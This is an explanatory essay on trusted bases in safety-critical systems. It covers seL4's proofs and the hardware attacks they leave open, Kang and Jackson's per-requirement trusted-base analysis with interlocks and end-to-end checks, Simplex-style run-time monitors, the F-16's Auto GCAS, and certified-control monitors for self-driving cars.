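| Version of the kernel | A small change to the code can invalidate the proof |

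The verified version also runs on only one processor core. The seL4 proofs once covered few of the hardware platforms that people used, but the share of Arm-based platforms they covered rose from 13% to 90% in a year, according to the seL4 Summit (2025).

With direct memory access, a network card writes each incoming packet to an address supplied by its driver, without involving the processor. A faulty driver that cannot write to the kernel's memory itself could therefore make the card do it. Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that checks the card's accesses against a separate table. The kernel must set up this table correctly, and the 2014 proof did not cover that.

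Weaknesses in memory chips can also break isolation, even when the software has no errors. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program or hold a page table. Heiser says that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave.

Timing leaks work even when no data changes. Suppose a program that encrypts messages and a spy program take turns on one processor and share its cache:

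1. The spy fills the cache with its own data.
2. The encryption program runs and pushes out some of that data. Which parts it pushes out depends on the secret key.
3. The spy reads its data again and measures how long each read takes. The slow reads show which parts are missing, and so reveal something about the key.

The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, use such a leak. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache. An attacker can trigger wrong guesses that make the processor read secret data, then use the traces to infer the data by timing memory accesses. The attacks affected most modern processors, even when the software had no bugs.

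Heiser's group at UNSW Sydney is trying to prevent these leaks with what it calls time protection. The operating system divides the cache between programs or clears it when switching between them. The group found that most processors gave the kernel no adequate way to do this, so it worked with chip designers in Zurich on a small addition to an open processor. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) covers the effort to extend the proofs to time protection, which the group had not completed by 2026.

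### The cost in speed

Isolation slows a computer mainly because processes have to send messages through the kernel instead of calling each other directly. seL4 is among the fastest microkernels, but its usual design for several cores lets only one core use the kernel at a time. Measurements presented at the seL4 Summit in 2026 show that the lock enforcing this rule can make critical kernel operations take around 50% longer. The UNSW researchers propose running a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which removes the lock. Heiser reports that work to verify this arrangement is under way.

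A 50% slowdown in kernel operations slows the whole system by far less, because the system spends only part of its time on them. If that share is 5%, the same work takes 2.5% longer, but if the system is badly divided and the share is 40%, it takes 20% longer. Designers can therefore reduce the slowdown by choosing boundaries that processes rarely need to cross.

Simpler components can also recover some of the lost speed. LionsOS is an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4. One of its network drivers, which a second-year student wrote, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. If no simple driver exists for a device, LionsOS can run the Linux driver in its own virtual machine, but this is slower and adds a lot of unverified code. Heiser advises against using such a driver for a safety-critical device.

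The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, so its speed is adequate for at least some commercial products. According to Heiser, a lack of expertise was the greater obstacle to adoption. seL4 has no file system, network software or drivers of its own, and most of its early users either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university.

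## Working out which parts a requirement depends on, from 2009

The people who wrote seL4's proofs listed what the proofs leave open, and the list for the microwave oven came from decades of incident reports. The designer of a new machine has neither source. Kang and Jackson, who described interlocks and isolation as ways to shrink a trusted base, also published a method for deriving the base from a design and checking that nothing is missing.

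### Arrows that start at a property

Software engineers have long drawn dependence diagrams, with a box for each component and an arrow from A to B if A needs B to work correctly. The arrow does not show what A needs B for, so a dependence that affects only a minor convenience looks the same as one that people's lives rely on. It also cannot show that a result needs two parts working together. For example, running a task every ten seconds requires both the scheduler and the task, although neither depends on the other.

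*Property-Part Diagrams* (Jackson and Kang, 2009) proposed a diagram with two kinds of node. A part is a software module, a device or a person. A property is a claim about observable behaviour, such as "no power reaches the transformer while the door is open". Each arrow runs from a property to a part or another property that helps establish it. Following the arrows from a property to the parts gives its "exposure", the parts whose failure might break it. Following them backwards from a part gives its "impact", the properties that its failure might break. In the oven, the arrows from the transformer property lead to the latch, the switches and the wiring, but not to the lamp.

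Jackson and Kang discovered an assumption they had missed when they drew such a diagram for a 30-line program. The program checks share prices every ten seconds and prints a message after a large move. They first drew the property "the timer runs each check every ten seconds" as depending only on the timer's code. But according to the timer's documentation, a slow task delays the tasks behind it, so the property also depends on every check finishing quickly. Each check waits for a remote server, so one slow reply could delay the checks on all the other shares.

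They also cite an analysis of a proton therapy machine, which treats tumours with a beam of protons. The critical property was that pressing the emergency button inserts a beam stop. This property depended on a much smaller part of the system than the whole, but still a larger part than a designer would want. The slides for the talk *dependence & dependability* (Jackson and Kang, 2009) trace the signal through about a dozen software routines, including one that looks up which treatment room has the beam. A button wired directly to the beam stop would not have depended on any of these routines.

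### One argument for each requirement

The 2010 method divides a system into domains and machines. A domain is a part of the world that designers must accept as it is, such as a network, a patient or a voter. A machine is a part that they build. Each domain has assumptions about its behaviour, and each machine has a specification. A requirement describes what people want in the world, often without mentioning any machine. The oven's requirement, for example, concerns microwaves and a door, not switches.

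Let D, M and R be the sets of domains, machines and requirements, and let OK be the set of all those whose assumptions, specification or requirement actually holds. The usual argument for a system is

(D ∪ M) ⊆ OK ⇒ R ⊆ OK.

In words, if every part works, the system meets every requirement. This argument gives no assurance once any part has failed. Kang and Jackson replace it with a separate argument for each requirement r:

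∀r ∈ R: TB(r) ⊆ OK ⇒ r ∈ OK.

TB(r) is the trusted base for r. If all its members do their jobs, r holds whatever the other parts do.

Suppose a system has 50 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all 50 work is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the most critical requirement depends on only four of them, the chance that all four work is 0.99⁴, or about 96%.

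Unlike a trusted computing base, TB(r) serves only one requirement, and its members may be scattered across the system. For each TB(r), the analyst has to assess sufficiency and confidence. The members are sufficient if the requirement logically has to hold when they all do their jobs. Confidence that each member will do its job depends on evidence, which may be a proof, test results or the judgement of someone who knows the domain.

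An interlock on the Airbus A320 failed the second test. It was designed to disable reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, whenever the aircraft was in the air. In Jackson and Kang's reconstruction, the argument assumed that an aircraft is airborne exactly when its wheels are not turning. At Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and aquaplaned, so its wheels did not turn. The interlock blocked reverse thrust for nine seconds, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and a pilot and a passenger died. The sensor and the software both met their specifications. Jackson (2013) calls such an argument "logical but unsound" in *5 criteria for credibility*.

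### Sending a file over an unreliable network

Kang and Jackson's main example is a system that copies a file from one computer to another. It has five parts: the sender's file system, the sending program, the network, the receiving program and the receiver's file system. In the simplest design all five have to work, but disks sometimes fail and networks sometimes lose or corrupt data.

An end-to-end check, which Saltzer and two colleagues described in 1984, reduces this dependence. It uses a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file should change the hash, and finding two files with the same hash should be impractical.

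1. The sending program reads the file and computes its hash.
2. It sends the file and the hash over the network.
3. The receiving program writes the file to disk, reads it back and computes the hash again.
4. If the two hashes match, the program reports success. Otherwise it reports a failure.

The old requirement was that the copy matches the original file. The new one is that the copy matches or the receiving program reports a failure. This is weaker, because a network that never delivers a file can still satisfy it. Kang and Jackson expected the weaker requirement to shrink the trusted base to the two programs.

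They tested this with Alloy, a modelling language whose tool checks every arrangement up to a chosen size for one that breaks a claim. They set the limit at five objects of each kind. They later added a second requirement, that the hashes should differ only if the transfer has failed, and the tool found three counterexamples.

| Requirement | Counterexample | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct copy or reported failure | The sender's file system supplies the wrong contents, and everything else works | Add the sender's file system to the trusted base |
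| Correct copy or reported failure | The network loses a block, but the receiver's file system happens to return the original contents when the program reads the bad copy back | Treat this as too unlikely, and add an assumption that excludes it |
| Different hashes only after a failed transfer | The file arrives intact, but the network corrupts the hash | Add the network and the receiver's file system, which makes all five parts trusted |

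The sender's file system is easy to overlook because if it supplies the wrong contents, the hash computed from them will still match at the other end. The second requirement has a much larger base but matters less, because breaking it is equivalent to a spurious trip and the sender only has to send the file again.

Kang and Jackson should have been more wary of excluding the counterexample, because their added assumption also rules out an ordinary failure. They reasoned that a faulty file system is extremely unlikely to produce contents with the right hash by chance. However, operating systems keep recently written data in memory, and a program that reads a file just after writing it often gets this copy instead of the one on disk. The hashes can then match even if the disk has stored the file wrongly.

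The network's quality still affects how long a transfer takes. If a file needs 1,000 packets and the network loses one packet in 1,000 without correcting the loss, only about 37% of attempts to send the file succeed, and the sender needs 2.7 attempts on average. In their companion paper, Kang and Jackson therefore suggest making the network reliable for speed, even though the critical requirement does not depend on it.

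### Two voting systems with four trusted parts each

Kang and Jackson also compared two ways of counting paper ballots. In both, the requirement is that the final tally match the voters' choices. In an ordinary optical scan election, voters collect a ballot at a check-in desk, mark it and feed it into a scanner. The scanner adds up the votes and an election official posts the result. The trusted base consists of the check-in desk, the voters, the scanner and the official.

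Scantegrity adds an end-to-end check to such a system. Marking a candidate on the ballot reveals a code, which the voter can keep as a receipt. After the election, a public website lists the codes so voters can look for their own. A published table links codes to candidates, so anyone can write a tabulator, a program that recounts the votes. An auditor compares the recount with the original count. The trusted base consists of the check-in desk, the voters, the tabulator and the auditor.

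Both bases have four members, but Kang and Jackson have more confidence in Scantegrity's. Researchers had found many ways to attack scanners, and most manufacturers kept their software secret. With Scantegrity, anybody can write a tabulator, and even the candidates can act as auditors. Kang's 2010 master's thesis, *A Framework for Dependability Analysis of Software Systems with Trusted Bases*, presents a more detailed model in which Scantegrity has the larger base, with six members against five. Both bases in this model also include the voting booth, and Scantegrity's includes the program that publishes the codes.

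The judgement depends on voters checking their receipts. The thesis's model assumes that all of them do, but in practice only some will. Suppose a scanner alters 100 votes and each of those voters has a 5% chance of checking. The chance that nobody notices is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the scanner alters only five votes, the chance is 77%, which could matter in a very close election. Kang and Jackson also asked one of Scantegrity's designers whether the trusted base was right. The designer agreed that it was, but may have overlooked the same things that the model leaves out.

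The thesis also shows how to use Alloy to find a candidate trusted base. The analysis starts from the statements that every part works and that the requirement fails, which contradict each other if the design is sound. Alloy then searches for a set of these statements that is still contradictory, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The parts that those statements describe form the candidate base.

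For the optical scan election, the first result left out the check-in desk and the booth. This was wrong, because turning voters away at the desk changes the tally. The error came from assuming that every voter's marked ballot shows the intended choice, which also implied that every voter had a marked ballot. Kang changed the assumption to say that if a voter marks a ballot, it shows the intended choice, and both missing parts then appeared in the trusted base. A surprisingly small trusted base can therefore mean that the analyst has assumed too much.

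### An interlock on a treatment beam

The same reasoning can show whether an interlock removes software from the trusted base. One example is a simplified Therac-25 whose turntable has only two positions, one with the X-ray target in the beam's path and one with the mirror. The critical requirement r is that the beam is on only while the target is in place. The real machine violated this requirement at Yakima in 1987.

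In the first design, a switch reports the turntable's position to a computer, and software decides whether the beam may come on. The argument for r is a chain:

beam on ⇒ computer commands it ⇒ software has recorded the switch as closed ⇒ switch is closed ⇒ target in place.

The accelerator, the software, the computer's input circuits and the switch must each make one step true. The software's step is the hardest to ensure, because any routine that can overwrite the recorded position can make it false. TB(r) may therefore include nearly all the software on the computer.

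The second design adds another position switch and a relay that carries the accelerator's power. Current reaches the relay's coil only through the new switch, and a spring opens the relay when the current stops. The chain becomes:

beam on ⇒ accelerator has power ⇒ relay coil has current ⇒ second switch is closed ⇒ target in place.

The software is not part of this chain, so r will still hold if the software commands the beam at the wrong moment. TB(r) now consists of the accelerator, the relay, the second switch, the wiring and the people who install and test them. Confidence that r holds still has to rest on evidence, because the relay's contacts can weld together and staff have to test for that.

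If the software also keeps its own check, two sets of parts can each establish r. Kang leaves the choice to the analyst, but suggests the set with fewer, simpler and more reliable parts, which here is the relay and its switch. The software check may still prevent an accident if the relay sticks, but the argument for r does not depend on it.

Two cheaper versions of the second design lose its main benefit. In one, the manufacturer fits a single position switch and the computer passes its reading on to the relay, so the coil has current whenever the software reports that the switch is closed, whether or not it is. In the other, the machine has a second switch, but the software reads it and drives the relay, so the relay, though separate hardware, only follows the software's output.

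Wiring one shared switch directly to both the relay and the computer may not be enough either. On many computers, software can turn an input connection into an output. A faulty program could then put a voltage on the shared wire and close the relay while the switch is open. A component that passes signals only towards the computer would prevent this, but that component would then have to be trusted too.

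| Design | What TB(r) contains, besides the accelerator, wiring and staff | Is the software in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software check alone | Switch, computer, software | Yes |
| Separate switch wired to a power relay | Second switch, relay | No |
| Shared switch, with the computer passing its reading to the relay | Switch, computer, software, relay | Yes |
| Separate switch, with software driving the relay | Second switch, computer, software, relay | Yes |
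| Shared switch, with a one-way connection to the computer | Switch, one-way component, relay | No |

The last design keeps the software out of the base, but one stuck switch defeats both the relay and the software's check. The design with separate switches avoids this common-cause failure, though another fault, such as a loose turntable, could still make both switches give false readings.

### A neutron therapy machine in Seattle

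The University of Washington Medical Center treated tumours with one of three neutron therapy machines in the United States, and had done so for about 30 years without a serious incident. Relays and simple controllers turned the beam on and off, so the machine could reach a safe state even if its main control software crashed. But Ernst, Grossman and colleagues point out in *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System* that this software also loaded each patient's prescription into the machine. An error there could give a patient too much radiation. The software was therefore part of the trusted base for delivering the right treatment, even though stopping the beam didn't depend on it.

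While the centre was replacing this software, Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016) built a dependability case for the machine, described in *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*. A dependability case is an explicit argument, with evidence for each step, that a system meets a requirement. The requirement was that the beam turns off if any setting moves outside the prescription's tolerance during treatment, unless the operator has given a manual override. The override lets treatment continue when a sensor gives a false alarm, but it makes the operator part of the trusted base.

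Slides from the project, Ernst, Grossman and colleagues, in *A Dependability Case Language for a Radiation Therapy System*, set out the argument for the angle of the treatment couch:

1. If the couch turns too far, the motion controller measures the wrong angle.
2. The control software receives this measurement over a network.
3. Unless there is an override, the software signals an interlock.
4. An industrial controller responds by opening a relay.
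5. Hard-wired circuits then shut off the beam.

The researchers wrote a verifier for the control software and a small program to check the industrial controller's logic. They relied on expert review for the network, the motion controller and the hard-wired circuits. The model and tools took only 2,700 lines of code, because each tool checked just the narrow properties the argument depended on.

The first version of the model omitted the assumption that the network delivers every message. Alloy found a case in which a lost message left the beam on, so the network belonged in the trusted base. A beam interlock could fail safely, as a railway track circuit does, if its relay stayed closed only while fresh "within tolerance" messages kept arriving. A lost message would then cause a spurious trip, but safety would still depend on the network never delivering old messages as new ones.

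The verifier found a dangerous fault in the control software that tests of the installed system could not have revealed. The software used a library function that selects the numbers between two positions in a list. According to the documentation, the selection includes the last position, but the installed version left it out. The control software worked correctly only because of this error. If the engineers had upgraded to a corrected library, the beam could have failed to turn off when a setting was out of tolerance.

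Another fault affected the gantry, which moves the beam around the patient. Angles of 0 and 360 degrees describe the same position, and the engineers wanted the software to accept either. Instead it accepted any two angles equally far from 180 degrees, so a gantry at 200 degrees satisfied a prescription for 160. A test with 0 and 360 degrees would have passed. The engineers discovered the fault early in the new software's first production run and told the researchers only that it concerned the gantry angle. The verifier then found it. This is good evidence that the verifier works, but the researchers had not finished that part of the case in time to stop the fault from reaching the machine.

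A simpler tool found 59 references to records that did not exist in the installation. Most pointed to records on another system, but three contained a misspelt name that would have prevented the operator from learning of certain errors. The dependability case also described a relay that did not exist. The researchers noticed this when they had to enter the relay's number into a checking tool. In a written argument without links to the actual equipment, the mistake could have gone unnoticed indefinitely.

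These results show that the approach can find serious faults in a carefully built machine, but the researchers did not test whether it finds more than other methods would for the same effort. The centre's engineers had already written a 200-page requirements document and a formal specification, which most projects lack.

### Bounds, assumptions and hidden connections

Alloy can miss a counterexample larger than its search limit. For the neutron machine the limit was ten events, enough to cover every known treatment scenario. But a search of ten events starting from zero would miss a fault like the one in the Therac-25 that occurred on every 256th pass. The Washington verifier avoids this problem for the control software because it checks what happens next from an arbitrary state, including one where a counter is about to overflow. This works because the software uses a fixed amount of memory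 and finishes each step in a limited time.

A result of "no counterexample" also relies on the search tool being correct, because it is harder for people to check than a counterexample, whose steps they can follow.

The tool accepts whatever the analyst enters as a fact. Kang and Jackson compare these facts to the axioms of a proof and want experts to examine them. The file-transfer example shows that experts should also ask what a fact rules out besides the failure it was written to rule out. Such a review has to be affordable, and the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) suggests that reviewing a dependability case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it.

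Parts outside TB(r) may behave in any way, but they can affect other parts only through the connections in the model. In the file-transfer model, the network can corrupt packets but cannot alter the receiving program's memory. On a real computer, a faulty driver might alter that memory. The full trusted base therefore includes whatever prevents this, usually the processor and the operating system's kernel. In their companion paper, Kang and Jackson warn that building and testing this separation can take more effort than a conventional design.

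The analysis can identify a part that does not deserve trust, but it does not provide a design that works without that part. Kang and Jackson acknowledged that they knew of no systematic way to find such a design. They described two general solutions, the end-to-end check and the kernel, and planned to collect more from successful systems. For the treatment beam, the analysis shows why software control leaves the software in the trusted base, but the designer still has to think of putting a switch in the power supply.

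## Safety monitors over learned controllers, from 2014

A switch in the power supply can protect a patient from a treatment beam because safety depends only on whether the target is in place. A moving vehicle is harder to protect because the same throttle command can be harmless at one moment and fatal a second later, depending on speed, distance and the state of the road. The software that chooses the command is also often a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that an engineer wrote and can check.

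Road testing cannot easily make up for the lack of a proof that a learned controller is safe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers. Any change to the software would invalidate the count. Engineers therefore often leave the complex controller unverified and put a simpler, checked component around it.

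### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in an article in 2001. It runs two controllers side by side. One performs well but may be too complicated to verify. The other is a conservative backup that engineers can check thoroughly. A small decision module chooses which of them operates the vehicle, and its choice depends on two sets of states:

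- The safe region contains every state in which the system is within its limits and no accident has happened.
- The recovery region is a smaller set inside it, from which the backup can always keep the system in the safe region.

The complex controller controls the system while it is well inside the recovery region, and the backup takes over at the boundary. In a related arrangement on the Boeing 777, a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. The simple shutdown channel at Sizewell B also backs up a complex one, but it only has to stop a reactor, whereas a Simplex backup has to steer or brake a moving machine.

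Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the term "run-time assurance" for Simplex and similar designs, which check a controller's commands while it operates. To show why two regions are needed, they describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the safe region because it has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

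### A car, a wall and half a second

Suppose a learned controller drives a car along a straight track towards a wall. The backup can do only one thing, which is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. If d is the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second, the safe region is d > 0. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the recovery region is

d > v²/10.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 40 metres.

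The decision module cannot simply wait for that boundary, because it checks the car only at intervals. Suppose it checks every half second, and the car can accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the learned controller presses the throttle to the floor just after a check. The module should therefore leave it in charge only if

d > 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/10.

The first term is the distance the car covers in half a second at its current speed, the second is the extra distance from accelerating, and the third is the stopping distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres per second the total is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres.

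| Time | Distance to the wall | Distance required at 20 m/s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 70 m | 54.35 m | Learned controller stays in charge |
| 0.5 s | 60 m | 54.35 m | Learned controller stays in charge |
| 1 s | 50 m | 54.35 m | Backup brakes |

The car stops 10 metres from the wall. If the learned controller had accelerated as hard as possible after the check at 60 metres, the car would have been 49.75 metres from the wall at the next check and moving at 21 metres per second. The backup would still have stopped it 5.65 metres from the wall.

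If the car passes one check, it will be in the recovery region at the next, whatever the learned controller does in between. By induction, no sequence of commands can drive the car into the wall, which is the kind of guarantee Rushby's condition requires of a safety kernel. The proof does not depend on the neural network's internals, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

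The proof depends on the numbers used in it. On a wet track where the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The module would still wait until the check at 50 metres, and the car would hit the wall at 10 metres per second. A cautious designer could assume the weaker braking everywhere, which raises the required distance to 83.75 metres. On a dry track, the backup would then take over about 29 metres earlier than necessary.

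In traffic, the guarantee also depends on assumptions about other drivers. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula for following another car that adds the three terms above and subtracts the distance the car in front needs to stop. If that car is also doing 20 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the formula subtracts 25 metres and requires a gap of 29.35 metres. The guarantee fails if the car in front hits a lorry and stops almost at once.

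Eberhart's team add a second backup for when the first one's assumption fails. In their example, a car has to pull over at a particular place. The first backup gets it there safely if the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the second backup only avoids a collision and no longer steers for the stopping place. The team proved both guarantees for a mathematical model of the traffic.

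### Switching and filtering

A decision module that returns control to the learned controller as soon as the car is back in the recovery region can "chatter". The backup brakes briefly, the learned controller accelerates again, and the cycle repeats, which wears out equipment and alarms passengers. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a further condition holds, such as the car having stopped. Another is to replace the switch with a filter, which changes each command only as much as safety requires.

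In the wall example, let h = d − v²/10 be the margin between the car's distance from the wall and its stopping distance. A filter could prevent this margin from shrinking by more than half its current size per second. For a car at 20 metres per second, the rule gives the following results.

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 96 m | 56 m | Any command, including full acceleration |
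| 80 m | 40 m | A steady speed or braking |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Braking at 5 m/s² |

If the learned controller outputs a command the filter does not allow, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed command. The car then slows gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment. The drawback, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is that the filter is more complicated and usually needs more computing power.

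Both tables rely on a formula for the boundary of the recovery region, but nobody has a usable formula for an aircraft among mountains. The computer can instead repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present position and intervene when the simulated path is about to become unsafe. The US Air Force uses this method to stop its fighters from hitting the ground.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

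The Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s in late 2014. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a web page from one of the system's developers. The complex controller that the system guards is a human pilot, who may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. It works like this:

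1. The computer takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre started now. On the F-16 there is only one such manoeuvre, a roll until the wings are level followed by a climb at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, with a safety buffer added.
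4. If the path would cut into the buffer, the computer takes over and flies the manoeuvre.
5. Once the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, the pilot gets control back.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system rolled the F-16 upright and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin says the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

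According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because accident data seemed not to justify it. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and doctor, found that the study behind this decision gave numbers of accidents without the hours flown. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were representative, they support a failure rate below about 1 in 560, with 95% confidence.

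#### Counting the saves

The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a 2 December report that Israel's F-16s would also get the system. Lockheed Martin's web page has the same figures next to text from 2019, so they may not be fully up to date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

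Part of the difficulty is deciding what would have happened without the activation. *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022), an article in the military safety magazine The Mobility Forum, describes three activations on another fighter, the F-22. The Air Force's safety centre counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin considered only one definite.

These cases are strong evidence that the system can save a pilot, especially when the pilot was unconscious. They do not give a success rate, because that would also require the number of dives in which the system failed to act or the pilot had turned it off. The research laboratory's statement that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is an estimate, not a measured rate.

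#### One and a half seconds

The designers gave the collision-avoidance system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

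To find out how late an intervention had to be, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The results led to a rule that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have left too little room to clear the terrain. By then, a pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

The "do no harm" requirement also bars the system from acting during landing or mid-air refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a part it relies on has failed. For example, if the navigation system gave the wrong direction for up, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Each option gives them a way to defeat the protection, but without these options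 the spurious trips might have led pilots to reject the system altogether.

The trusted base for avoiding the ground consists of the navigation system, the terrain map, the computer, the flight controls and a pilot who leaves the system on. No part of it has to interpret images. Other aircraft move, so they can't be mapped in advance as terrain can, and the Air Force and Lockheed Martin developed a separate system to avoid them.

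Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will also begin fitting the system to two of its carrier-based aircraft types. AI systems have begun to replace the pilot as the complex controller. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes test flights of F-16s that AI software can fly under human supervision. Auto GCAS would in principle work the same way whether a person or a neural network was flying, because it responds only to where the aircraft is heading.

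### Why perception breaks the scheme

In the wall example, the decision module was given the distance d. On a real road, d usually comes from software that interprets camera images or other sensor data, because maps don't show obstacles such as pedestrians. If that software overlooks a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead and reports that the road is clear for 200 metres, the car hits the lorry even though the module's arithmetic is correct. A monitor that relies on the same vision system as the controller therefore has that system in its trusted base, however small the monitor itself is.

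Jackson, who had earlier worked with Kang on trusted bases, and his co-authors see little hope of verifying the vision system instead. Engineers use machine learning for vision because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels amount to a pedestrian, so there is no specification to prove the system against. AI tools have made proofs much easier to produce since the paper was written, as the verification of the xv6 kernel shows, but a proof about the vision system would still need a specification.

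Another option is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. The team first found this attractive but then decided that it would not work. They want a monitor to have three properties:

- Verifiable: it is simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- Tolerant: it intervenes only when the controller's action would be dangerous.
- Sensitive: it prevents accidents across the range of ordinary driving conditions, instead of only making them less severe.

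A monitor can easily be any two of verifiable, sensitive to real dangers, and tolerant of harmless things. For example, one that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Jackson and colleagues argue that an ordinary car monitor cannot be all three, because telling real dangers from harmless things takes complicated perception, which is hard to verify.

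Falling snow, for example, can make a simple monitor hard to tune. Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser pulses and measures how far each travels before something reflects it. A simple monitor could brake whenever more than 10% of the pulses come back from too close, but it would miss a motorcycle that blocks only 5% of them. With a limit of 2%, it would detect the motorcycle but might also brake for snow. Adding a program that recognises snowflakes would solve the problem but would make the monitor much harder to verify.

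Existing and proposed commercial systems fit this pattern. Automatic emergency braking uses radar to detect a car close ahead, but it may brake too late to avoid the crash. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system to apply rules about safe distances can be both tolerant and sensitive, but nobody can verify that perception system.

The claim rests on examples rather than a proof, and whether it holds depends on the surroundings. Auto GCAS nearly has all three properties because it uses a map instead of perception. A shuttle on a fenced track might manage with a very simple sensor, since it should stop for anything ahead. The argument is persuasive for a car in ordinary traffic, and refuting it would take a working counterexample.

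### A certificate that the monitor only checks

Certified control relies on the fact that checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. The complex controller has to find evidence that its next action is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence.

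The controller puts the evidence into a "certificate", which contains the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings with a cryptographic code that the controller cannot produce, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but cannot invent or alter any.

For a car that wants to continue straight ahead, the procedure is as follows:

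1. The LiDAR measures thousands of points and signs them.
2. The controller removes the points it takes to be snowflakes, which it recognises because they have few neighbours.
3. It sends the monitor a selection of the remaining points, arranged in rows that cover the lane ahead.
4. The monitor checks that every point is farther away than the car's stopping distance.
5. It checks that the rows reach both edges of the lane as well as the top and bottom, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large.
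6. If all checks succeed, the car continues. Otherwise the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one, such as braking.

Each distant point is physical evidence that the laser pulse met nothing on the way. The monitor checks the gaps between these points and doesn't need to recognise snow or branches. Suppose neighbouring points are 4 centimetres apart and the largest permitted gap is 10. If the controller removes one point because of a snowflake, the gap grows to 8 centimetres and the certificate is still valid. If it misclassifies a branch as snow and removes three points in a row, the gap grows to 16 centimetres and the monitor rejects the certificate.

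The trusted base for this requirement now contains the sensor, the monitor, the brakes and the low-level software that operates them, but no longer the perception software. The certificate serves the same purpose as the hash in an end-to-end check of a file transfer.

### Confetti, cables and 32 lines

Jackson and colleagues tried the design on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate despite the confetti when the way was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. The missing points left a gap, and the monitor rejected the certificate. These demonstrations did not measure how often the monitor errs. The program assumed that the car was always at top speed, because the car could not measure its speed accurately enough.

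The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller functions that produced the certificate. All but 98 of the controller lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, so the team's own controller code was only about three times as long as the monitor. The comparison with all 2,162 lines is still the relevant one for verification, because a monitor that filtered snow itself would need the libraries too. The gap would be wider in a production car, whose perception software is far more complicated than a snow filter. However, the monitor was written in Python, so the trusted base still includes the software that runs Python programs. The team recommends a language better suited to verification for a real car.

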